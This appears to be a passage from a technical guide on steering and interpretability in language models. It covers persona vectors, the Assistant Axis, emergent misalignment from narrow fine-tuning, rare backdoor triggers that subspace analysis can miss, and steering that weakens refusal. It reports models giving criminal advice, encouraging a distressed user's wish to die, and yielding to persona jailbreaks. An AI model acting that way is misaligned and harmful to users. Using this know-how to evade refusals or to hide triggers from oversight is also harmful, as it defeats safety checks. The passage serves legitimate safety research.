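Researchers could label a reasoning model's reply as deceptive with more certainty if its chain of thought included a plan to mislead. But testing only such cases would not show whether the subspace also controls deception that the chain of thought doesn't mention.

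## Finding directions for persona shifts across a whole conversation

A chatbot can start as a helpful assistant and end up posing as a lonely user's only friend, although no single token marks the change. The cause may be a prompt that assigns a role, a conversation that gradually shifts the persona over many turns, or fine-tuning, which changes the weights so that the new character appears on prompts that never ask for it. The active subspace method differentiates a single number, so an experimenter first has to turn a long stretch of text into a score.

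### Scoring a whole response

Suppose $s_t$ measures the persona at token $t$, for example as the component of the activation along a known direction. The score of a reply with $T$ tokens is then the average

$$S = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t .$$

An average over the whole conversation can hide a brief lapse. If the component is 2 on 90 tokens and −8 on the other 10, the average is 1, which looks normal. Recording the lowest value and the average for each turn as well helps.

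The gradient of the average is harder to interpret. Pushing the activation $h$ changes how the model processes a given text, but it also changes which text $y$ the model writes. By the product rule,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[S] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla S(y,h)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[S(y,h)\,\nabla\log p(y \mid h)\right].$$

Backpropagating through a sampled reply while holding its text fixed gives only the first term. Estimating the second term requires the score-function estimator, which takes many replies per prompt. When a judge grades the text, the first term is zero because the grade can't change while the text is fixed.

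Many experiments avoid sampling by comparing two replies written in advance. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, use

$$\frac{1}{|y^{+}|}\log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^{-}|}\log p(y^{-} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ a misaligned reply and $y^{-}$ an aligned one. This score leaves out the way a model reacts to its own earlier words, which is how a small lapse can grow.

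A toy model shows how much a model's own earlier sentences can amplify a push out of character. Suppose a reply has ten sentences. After a sentence in its default character, the model has about a 5% chance of leaving that character in the next sentence (log-odds of −3). After a sentence out of character, it has about a 95% chance of staying out (log-odds of 3). A push adds the same small amount to both log-odds. If the reply is fixed and stays in character, the probability of leaving character at each sentence rises by 0.045 per unit of push. If the model writes its own text, the expected share of sentences out of character rises by 0.19 per unit, about four times as much, because each sentence out of character makes another more likely.

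Tests on fixed text can also miss a direction completely. A push that kept the model out of character longer, without making it leave character more often, would have no effect on a fixed reply that stays in the default character. Experimenters should therefore include replies that have already left the default character. Even sampled replies miss part of what happens in a conversation, because the user also responds to what the model writes.

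### Persona vectors

Most work on persona directions doesn't use gradients. The best-known method is persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works:

1. Take a description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophantic", and write prompts that bring it out and prompts that suppress it.
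2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have a judge model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and drop answers that fail either threshold.
4. Average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then subtract the mean of one group from the mean of the other.

The result is a difference of means in which each answer counts equally, whatever its length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, for a total of 100 answers per persona. The whole process can run automatically from a description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

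Chen and colleagues used the vectors to steer models, monitor changes during fine-tuning and filter training data. To monitor a model, a developer projects its activations onto a vector. The developer can measure training data the same way. If answers lie far along the "evil" vector, fine-tuning on them is likely to shift the model in that direction, so the developer can remove them first.

*PERSONA* (2026) measured how strongly such vectors can steer a model. A judge scored the model's inventiveness at 63.3 out of 100 without steering, 42.3 with the vector subtracted, 88.4 with it added and 96.1 at double strength. Carelessness rose from 2.8 without steering to 83.8 with the vector added and 96.2 at double strength. Traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, hardly responded even to strong steering. The carelessness scores flatten near 100, so the slope around one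 steering strength can be a poor guide to the effect of doubling or halving it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced persona vectors through the training of the open model OLMo 3 7B. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vector had a cosine of about 0.3 with the one from the end of pretraining, yet early vectors still steered the finished chat model. Moving the activation one unit along the earliest vector moves it only about 0.3 units along the later one. Either that small component is enough to steer the model, or other directions also control the persona, but computing a difference of means does not show which.

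Not every trait has a usable vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure failed for some traits, although a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model could recover the direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that adding and subtracting a vector had unequal effects, which suggests that altruism and its opposite may not lie on one line. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the most relevant to long conversations, looked for a direction behind giving in when a user pushes back and found none that was usable. A vector computed from single answers may therefore miss behaviour that appears only under repeated pressure.

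### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector covers one trait, while *The Assistant Axis* maps many characters at once in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts per role. They averaged the activations over each role's responses, treating full and partial role-play separately, and ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model.

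Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among roles. This is few compared with the thousands of numbers in an activation, but the components are directions in which roles differ, and some may not affect behaviour. The components explained only 19.4–33.6% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

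The first component was similar in all three models, with roles such as reviewer and consultant at one end and fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as another difference of means, the mean activation in the default character minus the mean over the fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

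Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human name or birthplace. Steering towards it reduced harmful replies to jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful persona to get around its safeguards. The models usually still answered these prompts, but redirected the user to something harmless.

#### Drift over a conversation

The researchers also had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its consciousness. In one conversation, Llama went on to endorse a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

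The latest user message predicted where the model's next reply would fall on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53–0.77), but only weakly predicted how far it would move from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). Drift probably grew through a loop with the user, in which an unusual reply prompts a more unusual message, rather than simply accumulating inside the model. A gradient taken within one turn can measure how the model responds to a message, but not how its reply affects the user's next message.

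Position on the axis only partly predicts harmful replies. Its correlation with the rate of harmful replies on the next turn was 0.39–0.52, so it accounts for about 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant persona, but playing a demon led to more harmful replies.

#### Limiting movement along the axis

To keep a model in character, the researchers used activation capping. If $v$ is the unit vector along the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed,

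$$h' = h - v\,\min(v^{\top}h - \tau,\; 0).$$

With $\tau = 5$, capping raises a component of 3 to 5 and leaves a component of 7 unchanged, while ablation would set both to zero. The researchers set $\tau$ to the 25th percentile of components recorded over default and role-play responses, which is close to the assistant's average. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, because capping a single layer was not enough.

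Capping reduced harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the worrying conversations with capping, the models suggested that isolated users talk to other people, and stopped encouraging delusions. The replays reused the original user messages, though, so they didn't show how a user would have reacted to the capped model.

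These results are good evidence that the axis affects behaviour, but the axis doesn't fully control it. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time, and cutting an 80% success rate by 60% would still leave 32%. The researchers also chose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds, so the result may be weaker on new prompts. They did not test reasoning models, and they turned off Qwen's thinking mode.

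### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can shift a model's persona on topics that the training data never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on the car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

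#### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment.

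The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The models became visibly misaligned only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, or 75% for code. However, the researchers had selected the feature using models known to have this problem, so the result does not show that they could detect an unfamiliar one.

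Several of the ten features had different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature produced them. A single misalignment score would hide this difference. The shift was easy to reverse in the insecure-code model, where 35 training steps, with four secure-code examples per step, reduced misalignment to 0.1%.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to four open-weight models. Steering with individual features raised misalignment rates to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back close to their original rates. The web documents that best matched these features included stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that models learn such characters in pretraining.

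#### Directions shared between models

Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models have similar misalignment directions, and that a direction from one model can suppress misalignment in another. Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the models also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and computed a difference-of-means direction over the response tokens for each copy. For each direction, they then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model along it.

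Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's outputs cut the share of misaligned replies from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. None of ten random sets of heads from the same layers reduced the share as much. The test used only nine prompts, but its intervals excluded zero.

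Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared directions in Qwen2.5 14B before any fine-tuning. The model reads the same generated neutral reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply is identical, the difference in activations reflects how the prompt described the speaker. An SVD of these differences gave four directions for each of four subjects. The subspaces for different subjects had an average squared cosine of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

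Nadaf tested control in several ways:

- **Removal during fine-tuning.** Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout training cut misaligned replies from 27.7% to 0.0%. A random subspace left them at 27.5%.
- **Removal afterwards.** Projecting it out of a fine-tuned model while it generated text removed only 36% of the misalignment.
- **Addition.** Adding the persona component to the original model raised misalignment with the dose, up to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.
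- **Removal from the weight gradient.** Preventing the weight updates from using the same subspace changed almost nothing (26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction).

One drawback of removing the direction during fine-tuning was that the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained on. The projection may have removed its ability to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf also reports that in Drake and Eberstadt's work on a 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, possibly because the optimiser compensated for the steering. That result comes from a single training run per condition.

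#### How reliable is the effect?

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found emergent misalignment more brittle than earlier work implied. Narrow fine-tuning could make models misaligned, but this depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Gradient norms and similarities between weight updates did not reliably signal when misalignment would appear.

Nadaf could not reproduce an important control either. In the original study, presenting the insecure code as teaching material largely prevented misalignment. Qwen2.5 14B models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned replies 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for those trained on the plain insecure code.

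Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to have a more regular effect. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical advice with many settings. The rate of unsafe medical answers predicted the rate of unsafe do-it-yourself advice along nearly the same curve for all of them ($R^2 = 0.97$). Predictions for a model left out of the fit were weaker, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67 over the unsafe-advice tests. Because this method needs no activations, a developer should rely on a persona vector to predict the effects of fine-tuning only if the vector predicts them better.

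Mukherjee and colleagues also found that training only the last three layers spread unsafe behaviour less than training only the first three. In Qwen2.5 14B, however, steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers. The best layers for limiting a persona during training may therefore not be the best ones to search for its direction.

### What an AGOP analysis could add

Researchers report small numbers of directions for personas, but these counts measure different things. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports another count, from an SVD of activations on misaligned responses.

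| Source | Directions | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | 1 per trait | Fixed by the method |
| *The Assistant Axis* | 4–19 | Components that explain 70% of the variance among roles |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | Autoencoder features that steered misalignment best |
| Nadaf | 4 per subject | Chosen rank of the subspace |
| *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* | 10 | Components that hold 60–70% of the variance in misaligned responses |

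None of these is the smallest number of directions needed to control a persona. An AGOP matrix $C$ of a persona score could help find it, starting with the directions researchers already have. If the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis of a persona space with $k$ dimensions, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{trace}(V^{\top}CV)}{\mathrm{trace}(C)}$$

is the share of the score's mean squared slope that lies in that space. A random subspace would have a share of about $k/d$, or 0.2% for 19 directions in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 8,192 numbers per activation. A share near that level would mean that the directions in which roles differ are mostly not the ones that affect the score. A high share would justify computing the eigenvectors of the small matrix $V^{\top}CV$ and steering along them.

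The matrix could also reveal directions whose effects depend on context. A direction that makes an angel kinder and a demon crueller might cancel out in a difference of means but still have a large eigenvalue. Scoring illegal advice, factual errors and sarcasm separately, then comparing their active subspaces, would show whether Wang and colleagues' different features reflect separate control directions.

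No published study appears to have computed the AGOP matrix of a model's own persona score with respect to its activations. The closest attempts differentiated something else:

- Davarmanesh and colleagues included personas among the concepts they steered with RFMs, and their directions succeeded on 62.7% of persona tests with tokens chosen by attention. Those gradients came from a classifier.
- Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used gradients to find prompts that move activations away from a persona direction. The direction itself was a difference of means or a combination of autoencoder features.
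- Nadaf differentiated a contrast between fixed misaligned and aligned replies, but with respect to the model's weights.

In Nadaf's experiments, the slope of a fixed-text score along the first training step predicted how much the score would change on different groups of prompts over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77–0.80. The first step on insecure code also raised the score slightly more than the first step on the teaching version, but the replies that the trained models wrote did not show that difference. An active subspace built from the same score might likewise control preferences between prepared replies without controlling what the model writes.

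A useful experiment would therefore compute the matrix from fixed replies, which takes two backward passes per pair, and check it against score-function gradients on a smaller set of prompts. It should compute and check separate matrices for early and late turns, because a direction that controls the persona in the first reply may not control it after ten turns of emotional conversation. The main baseline should be a persona vector at equal strength. In Labunets's refusal experiment, the leading singular direction was almost the same as a plain average, which suggests that the first eigenvector would bring only a small gain. Later eigenvectors would have to improve control in whole conversations to justify the extra computation.

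## When the assumptions fail and how to notice

A correctly computed active subspace can still give directions that fail to control the behaviour. The subspace depends on the units of the activations, the prompts in the sample, and gradients that describe only the effects of tiny changes. Steering with it also assumes that the directions act separately, that they have similar effects on every prompt, and that the text the model then writes does not counteract the steering.

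### Units and coordinates

The function $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ has gradient $(1, 2)$, so its active direction is $(0.45, 0.89)$. If $x_1$ is measured in units ten times larger, as in a change from millimetres to centimetres, then $u_1 = x_1/10$ and the same function becomes $10u_1 + 2x_2$, with active direction $(0.98, 0.20)$. The change of units alters the direction itself, not just its notation. In the old units, the new direction changes $x_1$ 50 times as much as $x_2$, whereas the first changes $x_2$ twice as much as $x_1$.

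Activations have no natural units, and their size varies a lot between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, each at one layer. A steering vector of length 100 would therefore be about 6% of the average activation length in the Qwen model and almost three times that length in the Llama model. *Angular Steering* recommends normalising activations, which removes differences in overall length but not differences between coordinates.

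Whitening deals with both. It transforms the activations so that their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes the identity, which makes one unit equal one standard deviation in every direction. The AGOP matrix becomes $\Sigma^{1/2}C\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, and its eigenvector $u$ corresponds to the push $\Sigma^{1/2}u$ in the original coordinates. If the gradient is the same vector $g$ everywhere, the push is proportional to $\Sigma g$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 in the old units, so $\Sigma g = (1, 2)$. In the new units, the first variance is 0.01 and the gradient is $(10, 2)$, so $\Sigma g = (0.1, 2)$, which converts back to $(1, 2)$ in the old units.

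The drawback is that the answer now depends on how much the activations vary. If the score is 100 times steeper along one direction but the activations vary 100 times less along it, whitening gives that direction no extra weight. This suits ablation, which can only remove what is already there, but it may miss a good direction for additive steering. The difference could be large in practice. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 directions in which activations varied most with the 15 to which the output was most sensitive. The mean cosine between the two subspaces was 0.077, about the same as for random subspaces. Whitening also needs enough data, because it ignores any part of a gradient outside the directions in which the sampled activations vary.

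Transformers tend to develop very large activations in a few fixed coordinates at the first token, which can badly distort the covariance matrix. Suppose such a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token of every 100-token prompt, and elsewhere has mean 0 and variance 1. Its variance over all positions is about 9,900, so whitening would multiply its weight in $\Sigma g$ by 9,900. This problem is likely if one or two coordinates hold nearly all of a direction's squared length, or if leaving out the first token changes the direction completely. The simplest remedy is to compute $\Sigma$ at the same token positions as the gradients and leave out the first token.

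A different architecture may not solve the problem. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The same large activations formed again inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made them larger.

No choice of units is correct, so it makes sense to compute the subspace with and without whitening, convert both results to the same coordinates, and steer along each. The ratio of slope to disturbance introduced earlier, $v^{\top}Cv / v^{\top}Fv$, avoids having to choose units, but only for small pushes.

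### Rare triggers and local differences

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in 1 prompt in 1,000. The squared slope along the controlling direction is 100 on those prompts and zero on all others. Averaged over all prompts, this gives the direction an eigenvalue of only 0.1. If ordinary directions have eigenvalues around 1, an experimenter who keeps only the few directions with the largest eigenvalues will discard the one that controls the misbehavior.

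The sample may not contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 random prompts all miss it is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%, and it takes about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Bootstrapping can't reveal the omission. Constantine and colleagues give a step function in many dimensions as the extreme case, since its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

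If the sample does include a triggered prompt, its gradient stands out before averaging. An experimenter should therefore read the prompts with the steepest gradients as well as checking the eigenvalues. Deliberately adding suspected triggers works better. With 50 triggered prompts out of 1,000, the eigenvalue rises from 0.1 to 5. But this requires a good guess at the trigger, which may be impossible if the trigger is a secret password. A low-dimensional active subspace is therefore no evidence that a model lacks hidden behaviours.

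Averages can also mislead when no input is rare. Zou and Lewis (2025), in *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations*, study the function $\exp(0.7x_1^2x_2 + 0.3x_2)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1. Over this unit square, the mean squared slope is slightly larger along $x_2$ than along $x_1$. But they divided the square into 10,000 cells and found that $x_1$ mattered more in 2,187 of them, mostly towards the corner $(1,1)$. At that corner, the function is 1.4 times as steep along $x_1$ as along $x_2$. At $x_1 = 0$, a small change in $x_1$ has no effect.

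Zou and Lewis propose measuring the distance between the subspace for each region and the one for the whole domain. For a language model, the regions could be topics, languages or types of request. A large distance for medical prompts would mean the overall subspace describes them poorly. The comparison covers only the regions someone thought to define, and it needs enough prompts in each, because a noisy estimate also produces a large distance.

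### Small changes and large pushes

A gradient describes the score close to the activation that the model already has. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) writes the effect of a push $\alpha d$ on some later feature $\phi$ as

$$\phi(h+\alpha d) - \phi(h) \approx \alpha\,\nabla\phi(h)^{\top}d ,$$

and uses this only as motivation for its experiments, because it holds for small pushes. Suppose the true change in a behaviour score is $\alpha - 0.1\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the gradient overestimates the change by about 5%. At $\alpha = 5$ it predicts 5 and the true change is 2.5. Beyond $\alpha = 10$ the push lowers the score.

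The gradient can also underestimate the effect of a large push. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the share of replies expressing a concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. At low strengths the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero even though a larger push would work.

At the other extreme, when $\alpha$ is very large, the prompt stops affecting the output. The model normalises the residual stream before each block and before the output, so as $\alpha$ grows, the normalised activation points closer to $v$. The later blocks can add only a bounded amount, because their inputs are normalised. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the output scores then converge to values that depend only on $v$ and its sign. Under steering for joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter".

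They also prove, for a simplified model, that the loss on ordinary text rises with the square of the steering strength near zero, and they observed the same U-shaped curve in real models. If the behaviour score changes in proportion to the strength over that range, halving the strength halves the change in behaviour but cuts the added loss to a quarter.

An experimenter can check for these problems by plotting the score and the loss on ordinary text at ten or so strengths of both signs. Where doubling the strength no longer doubles the effect, the original gradient has stopped being a good guide. The exact change in the score is

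$$f(h+\alpha v) - f(h) = \int_0^{\alpha} v^{\top}\nabla f(h+sv)\,ds ,$$

so gradients at several points along the push would account for the curvature. This multiplies the number of backward passes, and it covers only the directions already chosen. Another option is to steer along a curve. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved paths helped most where the activations lay on a strongly curved surface, in tests on two small models.

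#### One vector for four tasks

A larger multiple of a direction doesn't always produce more of the same feature, and adding two directions doesn't always combine their features, though many people who steer models assume both. Hewitt published counterexamples to both assumptions in November 2026. In the first experiment, a single steering vector learned by gradient descent steered a model for four different tasks, one at each of four strengths, including writing with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task.

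The slopes in an AGOP matrix are computed at strength zero, so they cannot show whether a direction has a different effect at higher strengths. Testing eigenvectors one at a time also does not show what effect their sum will have.

Although Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural, and notes that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. Hewitt accepts that some definition of naturalness might exclude the counterexamples, and agrees that additive steering and linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear.

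The success of linear methods therefore supports using a direction at tested strengths and in tested combinations, but not predicting its effect at twice the strength or assuming that it has one meaning. Hewitt's experiments show that such inferences fail for some vectors, but not how common those vectors are among directions found by the usual methods.

#### Features that mark a context

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a milder form of the same problem in sparse-autoencoder features. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, then confirm the name by steering at one strength. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was most active on statements in which an AI describes its own limits. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's replies to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature at strength 1,000 reduced this to zero. At 500, the replies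 were in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, subtracting a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with coherent replies in a collective "we".

So the feature's name described the context in which it was active, not the effect of changing it. Features that switch style cleanly may be uncommon. A planned search through 50 features in the Qwen model found no others, because pushing on a feature damaged the text before it changed the style.

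Common checks for damaged text can miss a loss of word variety. Software that looks for loops and unusual lengths flagged none of the replies in some conditions where word variety had fallen to a third of normal. A measure of word variety is easy to add, but each prompt needs its own baseline, since a recipe naturally repeats more words than an essay.

### Perpendicular directions that interact

The eigenvectors of an AGOP matrix are perpendicular, so ablating one leaves the activation's components along the others unchanged at that layer. But the ablation can still change those components in later layers. Suppose an activation is $(3, 1)$ and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second. The second coordinate normally becomes 4, but if we ablate the first coordinate beforehand, the second stays at 1.

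Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with refusal. They optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means and ran 128 harmful instructions through the model. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ satisfy it if, at every layer $\ell$,

$$\cos(h^{\ell}, r) = \cos(h^{\ell}_{-v}, r) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(h^{\ell}, v) = \cos(h^{\ell}_{-r}, v),$$

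where $h^{\ell}_{-v}$ is the activation when the model runs with $v$ ablated. Adding a penalty for violating this condition gave them the nearly independent refusal directions described earlier.

One can run the same check on an active subspace by ablating one eigenvector and plotting the activation's cosine with each of the others at every layer. It also helps to plot the raw components $r^{\top}h$, because ablation shortens the activation. If $v$ holds 19% of the squared length, removing it raises the cosine with every perpendicular direction by 11%, even if nothing else changes.

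Two directions can pass this test without having separate effects on behaviour. Each may be enough to cause a refusal without the other, like the five signals in the earlier example. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a case like this with three features whose pairwise cosines ranged from −0.02 to 0.24. The model could still write recipes and explain engines when they suppressed any one of the features. When they suppressed all three, some replies were grammatical but had placeholders where the content should be. A strict automatic check found this pattern in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the activations by the same amount along random directions.

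Ablating directions one at a time can therefore make a set of them look unimportant. With five directions, an experimenter can test all 31 combinations. Additive steering is harder to test exhaustively because each combination can be applied at many strengths. Interactions can also affect behaviours the experiment doesn't measure. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering for other behaviours changed how well models resisted jailbreaks, and attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the refusal subspace.

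### Directions that work on only some prompts

A steering vector can work on average but fail on many individual inputs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 36 datasets of two-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already reported similar reversals.

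The sign ratio $s$ offers an early warning for gradient directions. Let the slope along $w$ have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$ over prompts, so that $s = m^2/(m^2+\tau^2)$. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, the share of prompts on which a small push works backwards is

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

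| Sign ratio $s$ | Prompts with the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.16 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

If the slopes were normally distributed, failures on a third of prompts, as in Braun's tests, would correspond to a sign ratio of only 0.16. The slopes may not be normal, so it is better to count the negative ones directly.

#### Predicting reliability from activations

Other warning signs can be measured without gradients. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual question pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes overlapped less along the steering direction. Changing the prompts used to compute the vectors did not make steering reliable on the datasets where it had been unreliable. Vectors from seven types of prompt had pairwise cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they performed about equally well on average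 and tended to fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that some behaviours do not have a good linear approximation.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{\mathrm{trace}(\Sigma^{+}) + \mathrm{trace}(\Sigma^{-})},$$

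where $\Sigma^{+}$ and $\Sigma^{-}$ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. It had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer as steering strength increased. The correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the dataset or the layer.

They also built artificial activations with a known feature direction. In these activations, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction. This suggests that steering often fails because the estimated direction is wrong, although the artificial activations had a single correct direction by design.

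A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variance unexplained. The study used only multiple-choice questions and difference-of-means vectors, and it does not show that better separation causes better steering. The ratio also depends on units, since one irrelevant coordinate with a very large variance can bring it close to zero. A low ratio is a reason to look for a better direction or more varied prompts, but steering still needs to be tested even when the ratio is high.

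#### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of this unreliability is unavoidable. A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than $d$ concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Steering along one of these directions then changes other concepts too.

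For each prompt, they imagine a cylinder whose axis is the vector from the current output representation to one that expresses the target concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely lies exactly on this axis, so it also has a sideways component. The important part of that component lies in a plane perpendicular to the axis. In some sectors of the plane it helps bring out the concept, and in others it suppresses or delays the concept.

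We can predict the size of the sideways component from the axis, but not which sector is helpful. For example, suppose the axis is the two-dimensional vector $(2, 0)$, the sum of a target concept and everything else that has to change. The target could be $(1, 1)$ and the rest $(1, -1)$, or vice versa. The axis is the same in both cases, but an upward deviation adds to the target in the first and works against it in the second.

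Gao and colleagues found the predicted structure across 100 concepts and several models and steering methods. On this account, two steering vectors at equal angles to the axis can have opposite effects on the same prompt, and averaging over more examples would not fix this. But the proof assumes that the experimenter knows only the difference vector. An experimenter who also computes the gradient of the behaviour score on that prompt could learn which sideways changes help, at least for small pushes. That would mean computing a new direction for each prompt and giving up the idea of one small subspace for all of them.

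### Replies that counteract or amplify the push

A direction with a reliable effect on the next token can have a different effect on a long reply, because each new token also depends on the tokens the model has already generated. Azizi and colleagues added difference-of-means vectors intended to strengthen refusal of harmful requests, but refusals in the generated replies fell from 78% to 36–44% in a Qwen model and from 62% to 24–52% in a Llama model, depending on the layer. After they removed the most sensitive component, the same vectors raised refusals to 88–98% in the Qwen model and 74–76% in the Llama model.

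The vectors before and after this correction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.974 and performed almost the same in tests on the first token, but their effects differed more as the reply went on. In a Mistral model, the original vector's disturbance of the next-word predictions grew 3.8-fold over 100 tokens, compared with 2.5-fold for the corrected vector.

The text a model generates later can also counteract the steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models with features unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began with nonsense about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation while the steering was still on.

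Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of steered trials in this model and in under 1% in the four smaller ones. None occurred in the 7,892 trials without steering. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features that were more active during off-topic text. Ablating them reduced attempted corrections by 25%, while ablating random features with similar activity did not. These features therefore contribute to self-correction, but most of it does not depend on them.

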